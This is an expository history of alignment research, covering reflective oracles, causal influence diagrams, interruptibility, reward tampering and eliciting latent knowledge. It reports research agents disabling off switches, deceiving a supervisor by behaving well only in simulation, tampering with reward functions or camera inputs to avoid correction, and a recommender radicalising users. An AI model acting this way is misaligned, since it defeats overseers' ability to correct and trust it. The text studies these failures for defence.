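This condition is hard to meet because the opponent's true strategy is a best response to the opponent's own beliefs about the first player. The players need a class of strategies, and a prior over it, such that the best response to the prior is also in the class. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of this kind.

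Small classes of strategies with a grain of truth are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a fixed round, or forever, but defects permanently if the opponent defects first. A player who expects such an opponent does best to cooperate until defection seems imminent and then defect forever, which is a strategy of the same kind.

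If tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the class may no longer contain a player's best response. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes a player that thinks its opponent very probably always defects but might be playing tit for tat. The player's best strategy may be to defect until the opponent cooperates and then play tit for tat, which is not in the class. Adding that strategy usually creates another best response outside the class.

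### Why AIXI gives no weight to its equals

AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale. No computable environment can contain a second AIXI, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply to two AIXIs playing each other.

Extra computing power does not help. Suppose both players can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will stop. Each player can predict ordinary programs, but not an opponent with the same device, because that opponent could work out the prediction and do the opposite.

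In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use the game of matching pennies to illustrate the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the choices match while player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have read each other's code. If both could predict perfectly, both would always win, which is impossible. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither program finishes. The economist Ken Binmore had pointed out in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

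Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, both players choose heads half the time. But classical game theory treats players as special objects that the description of a game must list. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be ordinary parts of the world, "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". They were asking MIRI's question about embedded agents in game-theoretic terms.

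### The definition

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A query has three parts: a program $T$, which may also toss coins, an input $x$, and a rational number $p$ between 0 and 1. Roughly, it asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. Let $O(T,x,p)$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, and let $T^O$ be the program running with access to the oracle. Leike and colleagues call the oracle reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

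$$P(T^O(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P(T^O(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

When neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for every $p$ below 0.5 and 0 for every $p$ above 0.7. For $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7, neither condition applies, so the oracle can divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs in any proportion.

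A program $T$ can query the oracle about itself, with $p = 1/2$, and output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, the program outputs 0 with probability $q$ and 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $q$ is above 1/2, the program outputs 0 more than half the time. The second condition then requires $q = 0$, a contradiction.
- If $q$ is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The first condition then requires $q = 1$, another contradiction.
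- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 0 and 1 equally often. Neither condition applies, so there is no contradiction.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. If the query uses $p = 0.7$ instead, the same reasoning gives $q = 0.3$, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

An oracle must answer questions about all such programs at once, including programs that ask it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists, using a fixed-point theorem to show that some set of answers is consistent with the behaviour those answers produce in the programs. Their proof did not show how to find those answers.

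### How an agent uses the oracle

Consider an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, whose expected utilities $U(0)$ and $U(1)$ lie between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues have it query the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{U(1)-U(0)+1}{2}$$

The program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes the action the oracle returns. If action 0 has utility 0.8 and action 1 has utility 0.6, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle must return 0. The agent makes a single query and never runs its opponent's code, which avoids the infinite loop.

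When the two actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise. Two such agents playing matching pennies must both find heads and tails equally good. If either favoured heads, the other would have a strictly better action and would take it every time, and the first would then do better by switching. So both play heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium in a one-off game. They also proved that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one the agents play.

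### What the UAI paper proved

Leike and colleagues moved from one-off games to infinite ones in which the players learn. They fixed one reflective oracle and considered all environments that probabilistic programs can produce with its help. The oracle assigns any probability left over when a program runs forever, the same kind of gap that makes joint AIXI's predictions fail to converge. They assumed rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and observations, and a computable discount function with a finite sum.

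In their solution, a program with the oracle can compute the Bayesian mixture of all the environments in the class, so the mixture is itself in the class. Such a program can also compute an optimal policy for any environment in the class, by comparing actions as above, so it can compute the best response to the mixture. Since the rules of a game and the other players' policies together make up an environment, a reflective version of AIXI gives positive probability to worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. Its policy may have to randomise when actions tie. Deterministic optimal policies exist, but typically no program with the oracle can compute them.

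Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to its answers. At stage $k$, the program assigns rounded answers to the first $k$ queries in a list of all possible queries, runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps, and checks whether the results violate either condition. If they don't, it moves on to finer answers and more queries. If it gets stuck, it backtracks. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program backtracks to any given stage only finitely often. Nobody can tell from the current guess how close it is to the final answer. The result also implies that a reflective oracle cannot solve the halting problem.

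What the players achieve depends on what they know and how they choose. Every row of this table assumes that they share one oracle.

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and one another's strategies | Best response | An exact Nash equilibrium exists, and the players would act optimally even in situations that never arise |
| The game, which repeats forever, but not the strategies | Best response to Bayesian beliefs | Play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium |
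| Neither | Best response to Bayesian beliefs | Play may never approach equilibrium |
| Neither | Thompson sampling | For each player, the probability of being within ε of a best response tends to 1 |

The failure in the third row comes from the dogmatic priors that Leike and Hutter had described in 2015. Suppose one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but each has a dogmatic prior in favour of its own routine, so it never changes.

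Thompson sampling avoids the problem by exploring. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then picks again. Because it sometimes picks unlikely environments, it tries actions that a Bayesian agent would avoid. In another paper at UAI in 2016, Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved that such an agent's expected shortfall from the best policy tends to zero in any environment of a countable class. Each agent's environment includes the other players, so the theorem applies to all of them at once. Since some reflective oracle is limit-computable, limit-computable strategies exist for which this shortfall tends to zero in every computable game.

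However, the players may still do badly, because a player whose exploration has permanently ruined its prospects still counts as playing a best response. Players who don't know the game also cannot learn what would happen in situations they never reach.

### Getting past the impossibility theorems

Game theorists had good reason to doubt that a large class could work. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, described very simple games in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. They added a small random amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players in matching pennies never randomise. A player who had learned to predict a deterministic opponent would exploit it, and a rational opponent would not let that continue.

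Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) reply in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that payoffs with arbitrary real numbers added to them fall outside their countable class. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values of two actions exactly equal. This answers the objection, but the result then depends heavily on the oracle keeping the players' estimates exactly tied.

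John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, a class of strategies cannot have all of several attractive properties. The reflective class lacks purity, which requires every randomising strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy with no such counterpart. In round $t$ it queries the oracle about the $t$-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite, so every deterministic program disagrees with it in at least one round.

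### From a MIRI report to UAI

MIRI released two reports on reflective oracles in April 2015, one on game theory and one on AIXI (MIRI, *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, 2015). Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor of MIRI wrote the game theory report with Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley. In July, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor presented the AIXI work, *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015), at a conference on artificial general intelligence. A five-page version of the game theory report by Fallenstein and colleagues went to LORI, an international workshop on logic, rationality and interaction that met in Taipei that October, and Springer published the workshop's proceedings.

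The UAI paper lists Jan Leike at the Australian National University and Taylor and Fallenstein at MIRI. MIRI credits Taylor and Fallenstein with the formalism and Leike with leading the work that applied it to the grain of truth problem. Leike had already published with Hutter at UAI and COLT in 2015. The paper only summarises the results on several agents, and their proofs are in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

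The problem was also recognized outside MIRI. Kalai and Lehrer had published their theorem in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, and Hutter had listed the grain of truth problem as an open question in 2009. Leike and colleagues opened their paper with that problem rather than the place of agents in physics, and included a small dictionary for game theorists. A referee could see why a solution would matter without caring about embedded agents or AI alignment.

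### The 2025 papers

In their 2016 solution, Leike and colleagues stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to Bayesian players who share an oracle, but they did not construct the class of strategies the theorem requires. Wyeth and colleagues constructed it and supplied the proof. Each player models every opponent with a single mixed strategy. For each strategy in the class, the mixed strategy gives any sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. They also showed that the players need not know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the earlier paper had claimed. They extended reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs, and showed that Self-AIXI, the agent that is uncertain about its own policy, can have consistent beliefs about itself.

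Leike and Taylor were co-authors again, but Leike had moved to the AI company Anthropic and Taylor to the Median Group. Wyeth was at the University of Waterloo. In the forum post *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, Wyeth called the work a "journal version" of the UAI paper and said it had not yet reached a journal "because peer review is slow".

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, though they think it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. An agent predicting itself can also sensibly use one oracle for itself and its environment. The assumption is the theory's weakest point as an account of how strangers reach equilibrium, because agreeing on an oracle already settles much of what they would otherwise have to coordinate.

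*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops this last case. A team at Google published it with Hutter in November 2025. Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with "universes" that include the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. They use reflective oracles, which they call a "landmark mathematical construction", to guarantee a grain of truth for a class that includes every computable universe.

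Fallenstein and colleagues' earlier agents consider only what an action causes, so two copies playing a one-off prisoner's dilemma both defect. Meulemans and colleagues' agents also treat an action as evidence about what similar agents will do. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent that expects its opponent to make the same choice with probability $m$ expects $2m$ from cooperating and $3-2m$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $m$ is above 3/4. At $m = 0.98$, it expects 1.96 from cooperating and 1.04 from defecting.

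Solomonoff's prior favors this similarity without an extra assumption, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium that allow for correlations between agents' choices. They prove that their agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with those of others. These beliefs can be wrong, so an agent may cooperate because it believes in a correlation that does not exist.

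None of these agents could run on a real computer. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI's unlimited computation a serious limitation and its main one, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. Reflective AIXI is limit-computable, which makes it easier to approximate than ordinary AIXI has been shown to be but doesn't bound how long the approximation takes. The Google agents that use Solomonoff's prior rely on the same oracle and have the same limitation.

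## Causal influence diagrams at DeepMind

At DeepMind, Tom Everitt, a former student of Hutter's, turned to the question of which parts of the world a system would benefit from influencing, given what it is trained to maximise. This question applies to ordinary machine learning systems as well as to ideal agents. To answer it, Everitt and a changing group of co-authors used causal influence diagrams (CIDs), graphs that show what an agent knows, what it decides and what it is trying to maximise. The graph alone is often enough to rule out an incentive, without numbers or details of the learning algorithm.

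### Causal graphs and decisions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the arrows never form a loop. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, each variable also has a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a random term. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. For example, soaking a lawn with a hose will make the grass grow greener, but it won't change the chance that it rained yesterday.

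Influence travels only in the direction of the arrows, but information can also travel against them, since wet ground is evidence of rain. A rule called d-separation determines which paths carry information once an observer knows some of the variables. Knowing a variable in the middle of a path usually blocks the path. But if two arrows on the path both point into that variable, the path carries no information until the observer learns the variable or one of its effects. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but if the ground is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

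Ronald Howard and James Matheson described influence diagrams in 1984 as a tool for decision analysts, who advise people facing hard choices. The diagrams are graphs with special nodes for the choice and for the value of the outcome. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues interpreted these diagrams causally, following Pearl, and used them to predict how a trained system would behave rather than to advise a person.

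A CID has square nodes for decisions, diamonds for utilities and round nodes for everything else. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. No function determines a decision's value until the agent chooses a policy, and it chooses the policy that maximises the expected sum of the utilities.

### A recommender system

Everitt and colleagues' main safety example is a system that picks posts to show a user and tries to maximise clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They do not want the system to make the user's opinions more extreme so that the user clicks more predictably. The diagram has five nodes and these arrows:

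- The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the system sees before it chooses the posts.
- The original opinions and the posts both affect the user's later, influenced opinions.
- The posts and the influenced opinions both affect the number of clicks.

Suppose a user starts out moderate and would click on 5 calm posts or 4 divisive ones. Calm posts leave the user moderate, but divisive posts make the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 8 divisive posts. The system therefore shows divisive posts, which get 8 clicks rather than 5. If it could not change the user's opinions, it would show calm posts.

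### Four incentive concepts

A variable has value of information if the agent could get more utility by learning it before deciding. Howard introduced the idea in 1966. The graphical test adds an arrow from the variable to the decision, then uses d-separation to check whether the variable still carries information about the utility given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The user's original opinions pass the test because the system's model of them may be inaccurate and the real opinions affect the clicks. The test does not apply to variables downstream of the decision, since the added arrow would create a cycle.

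A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, intervening on it would change the decision in at least some circumstances. To test for one, an analyst deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that are useless to the agent, then looks for a directed path from the variable to the decision. In the recommender, a path runs from the original opinions through the model to the posts, which is what the designers want. Designers would also want a system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button.

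A response incentive can be a fault, as in Everitt and colleagues' other main example, a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They assume that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects the student's education and grades, and that gender affects neither. The arrow from gender to the prediction is removed because it is useless, but the path from race through school remains. An accurate predictor may therefore treat applicants differently by race without seeing their race, and the remedy is to withhold the school from the predictor. Everitt and colleagues proved that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy violates counterfactual fairness, a standard fairness researchers had already defined.

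Value of control also comes from decision analysis. Ross Shachter and David Heckerman described it as the most that a decision maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable, in a definition that *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes. Formally, a variable $X$ has positive value of control if the agent could get more utility by choosing a new function $g$ for $X$ along with its policy $\pi$:

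$$\max_{\pi,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_g] \;>\; \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$$

A variable $X$ passes the test if there is a directed path from $X$ to a utility node after the useless observations are deleted. In the recommender, every variable except the decision passes. For example, the system would gain from changing the user's original opinions, although it has no way to do so.

An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can influence the variable as well as gain from doing so. Let $X_d$ be the value $X$ would take if the agent made decision $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ took that value while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and some observation $o$,

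$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o]$$

In the numerical example, the optimal policy shows divisive posts and gets 8 clicks. If the user saw the same posts but kept the opinions that calm posts would have left them with, the system would get only 4. The system therefore gets the other 4 clicks by influencing the user's opinions. The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node.

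The four tests give these results for the recommender:

| | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Does not apply | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Does not apply | No | Yes | Yes |

Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if a variable that fails it cannot have the incentive, whatever the graph's functions and probabilities. It is complete if, for every variable that passes, some choice of functions and probabilities produces the incentive, so no test based on the graph alone could do better. A "yes" in the table therefore means only that the incentive is possible. For example, if divisive posts had no effect on how often people click, the system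 would have no reason to show them, but the graph would look the same.

The tests also cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and they require someone to supply the graph. Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the relevant arrows because they chose the objective and the inputs. That is true of the arrow from clicks to reward, but less so of the arrow from posts to opinions, which is a claim about human psychology.

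### Changing the objective

Everitt and colleagues fix the recommender by changing only its reward. The system maximises the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, rather than actual clicks. The influenced opinions no longer lead to the utility node, so the instrumental control incentive disappears. In the numerical example, the model predicts that the original, moderate user would click 5 times on calm posts and 4 times on divisive ones, so the system shows the calm posts.

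The prediction has to describe the user as they were before the system influenced them. If a model were trained on people who had already read a long series of divisive posts, its predictions would reflect the influence of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it on its own.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected in the forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* that the new objective does not stop the system from influencing opinions, because the arrow from posts to opinions is still there. If moderate users clicked on 6 divisive posts instead of 4, the redesigned system would show them divisive posts and make them angry, although it gained nothing from the anger. The CID researchers agreed in a reply that a variable without a control incentive may still change as a side effect. They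 had originally called the concept a "control incentive" and added "instrumental" to make the distinction clear.

The new name is more accurate, but a designer who doesn't want the agent to change users' opinions also needs to rule out side effects. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) covers side effects with another concept, the impact incentive, which applies whether or not the agent benefits from its influence and has its own sound and complete test.

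### Which learning algorithms resist interruption?

MIRI's shutdown problem is to find preferences that would make an agent accept being switched off. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied the related question of whether agents trained with existing reinforcement learning algorithms learn to avoid a supervisor who sometimes overrides their actions.

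Laurent Orseau and Armstrong had shown at UAI in 2016 that interruptions do not affect one common algorithm, Q-learning, but do affect another, Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt extended the result to any rule that can replace the action the policy chose with a different one. The rule may depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects an agent before letting it continue.

Q-learning learns a value for each action $a$ in each state $s$. Apart from averaging over chance, the values it settles on satisfy

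$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The maximum assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action, so the supervisor never enters the equation. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered, provided that training covers every action in every state infinitely often.

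Sarsa uses the value of an actual next action instead of the best one. It can be applied in two ways when a supervisor interferes. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy chose, so it ignores the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was carried out, so it accounts for later interference but not for interference with its present action. Evolution strategies try many policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so they account for every effect of the supervisor.

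Langlois and Everitt tested all four on three small tasks. In the first, the agent has to reach a goal, and a supervisor may stop it on the way unless the agent has pressed a button that disables its off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky on the direct route gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random.

In the third task, the agent chooses between a simulated and a real version of the same job. Doing the job properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. The supervisor simulates the agent before letting it act in reality. If the agent exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real job, with a penalty of 3.

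| Algorithm | Disables its off switch | Drinks the whisky | Simulation and reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw in both, and the supervisor stops it |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses reality, behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality |

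On the third task, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most reward, by deceiving the supervisor. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt say these two are arguably the most desirable of the four, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed.

The same algorithms leave the off switch alone and drink the whisky, because they ignore any difference between the chosen action and the executed one, whether a supervisor or damage to the agent causes it. A designer can get both behaviours right in the whisky task by treating the drunken moves as part of the environment, but this does not work when the interference depends on the whole policy.

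The proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, which large neural networks do not do. Langlois and Everitt also found that REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly, behaves differently from all four, and they left its exact behaviour to later work. Their results still refute the common assumption that reinforcement learning always produces agents that maximise reward, since Q-learning can keep earning close to the lowest possible score.

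### Reward tampering

An agent may also interfere with the process that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) connects this problem to two of MIRI's, corrigibility and embedded agency. An agent that prevents people from correcting its reward function fails to be corrigible. Tampering with the reward process is also a problem of embedded agency because many people think of that process as part of the agent.

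Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also change the numbers itself by stepping on two tiles that flip their signs. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. The diagram has a directed path from the agent's actions through the reward function to the reward, so tampering can be an instrumental goal.

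One solution, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function. Whether this works depends on how the agent plans. If it takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so in the example it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it would always keep its current goal, it has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the tiles, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

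Another solution is for the agent to maximise the reward the user intends, which the agent cannot change, and to treat the user's actions as evidence about that reward. Such an agent goes straight to the user and then collects diamonds. It still has an incentive to make the evidence more informative, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. The designer must also give it a correct account of how the user's behaviour reflects the user's wishes, because the agent never observes the intended reward.

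The agent can also leave the reward function alone and feed it false information. In a second version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera. Everitt and colleagues' main remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of for what its camera shows. An agent that predicts its future observations well has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. The reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misinterprets.

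Everitt and colleagues took most of these designs from earlier work. Their contribution was to show which arrow each design removes and which assumptions the removal needs. One assumption is that the reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the function, as in games where programs read each other's code, because an agent might then change its goals to convince them that it will cooperate. The designs also don't ensure that the original reward function is good.

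### From preprints to AAAI

The first CID paper was the 2019 preprint that quotes the wizard definition. It called value of information an "observation incentive" and value of control an "intervention incentive". A follow-up at an AAAI workshop, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), pointed out that these definitions overstated what shapes an agent's behaviour. For example, a chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, so the 2019 definition gave it an intervention incentive on the resignation, although it might be unable to cause one. The workshop paper therefore introduced the concepts that became response incentives and instrumental control incentives. The 2021 AAAI paper combined the two manuscripts and returned to the established names "value of information" and "value of control".

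Everitt and colleagues published the paper in AAAI's track on the philosophy and ethics of AI, but one of its theorems came from an older problem in decision analysis. Researchers had proved the test for value of information sound by 1998, and Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen tried to prove it complete in a 1999 UAI paper. Everitt and colleagues found a mistake in that attempt and gave the first correct proof. After they posted their preprint, two other groups of causality researchers independently found the same result, and one published it at NeurIPS in 2020. At least this theorem interested researchers for reasons unrelated to AI alignment.

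According to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Everitt and the institute's Ryan Carey founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020 with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. Its members included DeepMind staff, such as Shane Legg, and doctoral students, such as Carey and Toronto's Eric Langlois. The group was partly an offshoot of the AIXI school through Everitt and Legg.

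The Causal Incentives Working Group lists 15 papers from 2021 to 2024 at major AI and game theory venues or in journals. Five appeared at AAAI, two at NeurIPS, and two in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The reward tampering paper appeared in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal. *Human Control*, which Carey and Everitt presented at UAI in 2023, studied variants of corrigibility, one of the six topics on MIRI's 2014 agenda. Apart from early manuscripts that later papers replaced, only one research paper on the list had no venue. It was about decision theories, another of MIRI's topics, but a single preprint is weak evidence that referees disliked the subject.

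In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Carey and colleagues wrote that the approach helped because CIDs build on causality and influence diagrams, so they could "leverage the deep thinking that's already been done in these fields". The post explained results that they had also sent to conferences.

By 2021 other groups had also used the diagrams to analyse agents with no incentive to break out of a sealed room and agents indifferent to human intervention. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of that field, summarised the incentive concepts for readers who mostly did not work on alignment.

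### More than one decision

The 2021 theorems cover only a single decision. They can be applied to several by treating an agent's whole policy as one decision, as Langlois and Everitt did, or by holding every other decision fixed. Everitt, Fox and colleagues later acknowledged that the first approach works only with one agent and hides which action an incentive belongs to, and that the second assumes other agents would not adapt. An opponent who knows that an agent has learned something, for example, may well become more cautious. A paper at AAAI in 2022 gave a complete test for value of information with several decisions, provided that the agent remembers enough of what it knew and did earlier.

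The single-agent test can mislead when applied to actor-critic systems, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, and its utility is the score the critic gives them. The critic predicts the reward, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. The actor's action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. The test finds no instrumental control incentive on the state for either part, yet the system as a whole acts as if it were trying to control the state to get reward.

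Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) resolved the puzzle in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They defined when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one, including how the agents in it respond to changes. They then proved that a model with a single agent maximising reward correctly summarises the actor and critic together. The ordinary test finds the incentive in that simpler model.

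Researchers can use the same definition to study when a group of people behaves like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with a baseline that predicted no change, this reduced the error by 95% under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others, and by 89% under median voting. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9% worse than the baseline.

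### Honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2026) applied CIDs to a problem that began in the alignment community. In a 2021 online document, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu had asked how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers cannot check. Friedl and colleagues represent what the developers cannot observe as a variable with no arrow to the training reward. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own causal model of the world, and truthful if it is correct.

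A system that labels computer code as correct or faulty, with a human engineer judging its labels, could learn either to give its own best judgement or to predict what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn, every sufficiently capable system will predict the engineer. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, both kinds of system get the same reward throughout training, so a training method that does not favour one equally capable system over another may produce either kind.

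The second result is the impossibility theorem of the title, and its proof is short once the definitions are in place. It shows that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, not that training will produce a dishonest one. It does not cover methods that favour honest systems on other grounds, such as examining their internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest trying. They also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they do not address the possible mismatch that Christiano, Cotra and Xu had regarded as part of the problem.

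## Theorems about agents and their world models

Friedl and colleagues define honesty in terms of a system's own causal model of the world, so they assume that a capable system has one. In 1970, two cyberneticists, who studied how machines and organisms regulate themselves, tried to prove a similar claim. Researchers at DeepMind proved much stronger results in 2024 and 2025. They all wanted to know what must be true inside any competent system.

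### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby called their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator keeps an outcome steady in spite of disturbances. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses the usual example of a thermostat. The changing outside temperature and the thermostat's response together determine the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome, which is low when the outcome is nearly always the same.

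Suppose on cold days a thermostat sometimes turns the heater on and sometimes leaves it off, so the room ends up at one of two temperatures. If it always used the setting that leads to the more common temperature, the room would be more predictable. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives one fixed response to each disturbance. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from disturbances to responses a model of the system.

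However, the mapping may be constant. If a building is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees in any weather, a thermostat that is always off regulates it perfectly. The thermostat would count as a model although it contains no information about the weather. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who writes about agents on LessWrong, called the 1970 paper's title and summary the "most misleading" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. He wrote that the claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them.

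Other forum writers mostly agreed. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. By then the original paper had more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation*, and many readers may have relied on its title. The original theorem does not prove the claim people cite it for, that a good regulator must be able to predict what it regulates. Wentworth also proved a better version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of the system, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends that version.

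### Selection theorems

In September 2021, *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a broader programme. Wentworth used the term "selection theorem" for a result describing the kinds of agent that natural selection, machine learning or economic competition would favour across a broad class of environments. He wanted such theorems to reveal an agent's "type signature", a programmer's term for the kinds of input and output a function has. For an agent, this includes what sort of thing a goal is and what data structure could represent a world model. Wentworth found no agreement even about goals. Economists' theorems define utility over the outcomes of bets, AI researchers often define it over states of the world, and people seem to care about things that exist only as variables in their own models of the world.

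The best-known examples are the coherence theorems, which derive utility functions from consistent preferences. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. Competition should eliminate such agents. A variant covers agents with internal states, which may have several utility functions and accept only trades that reduce none of them.

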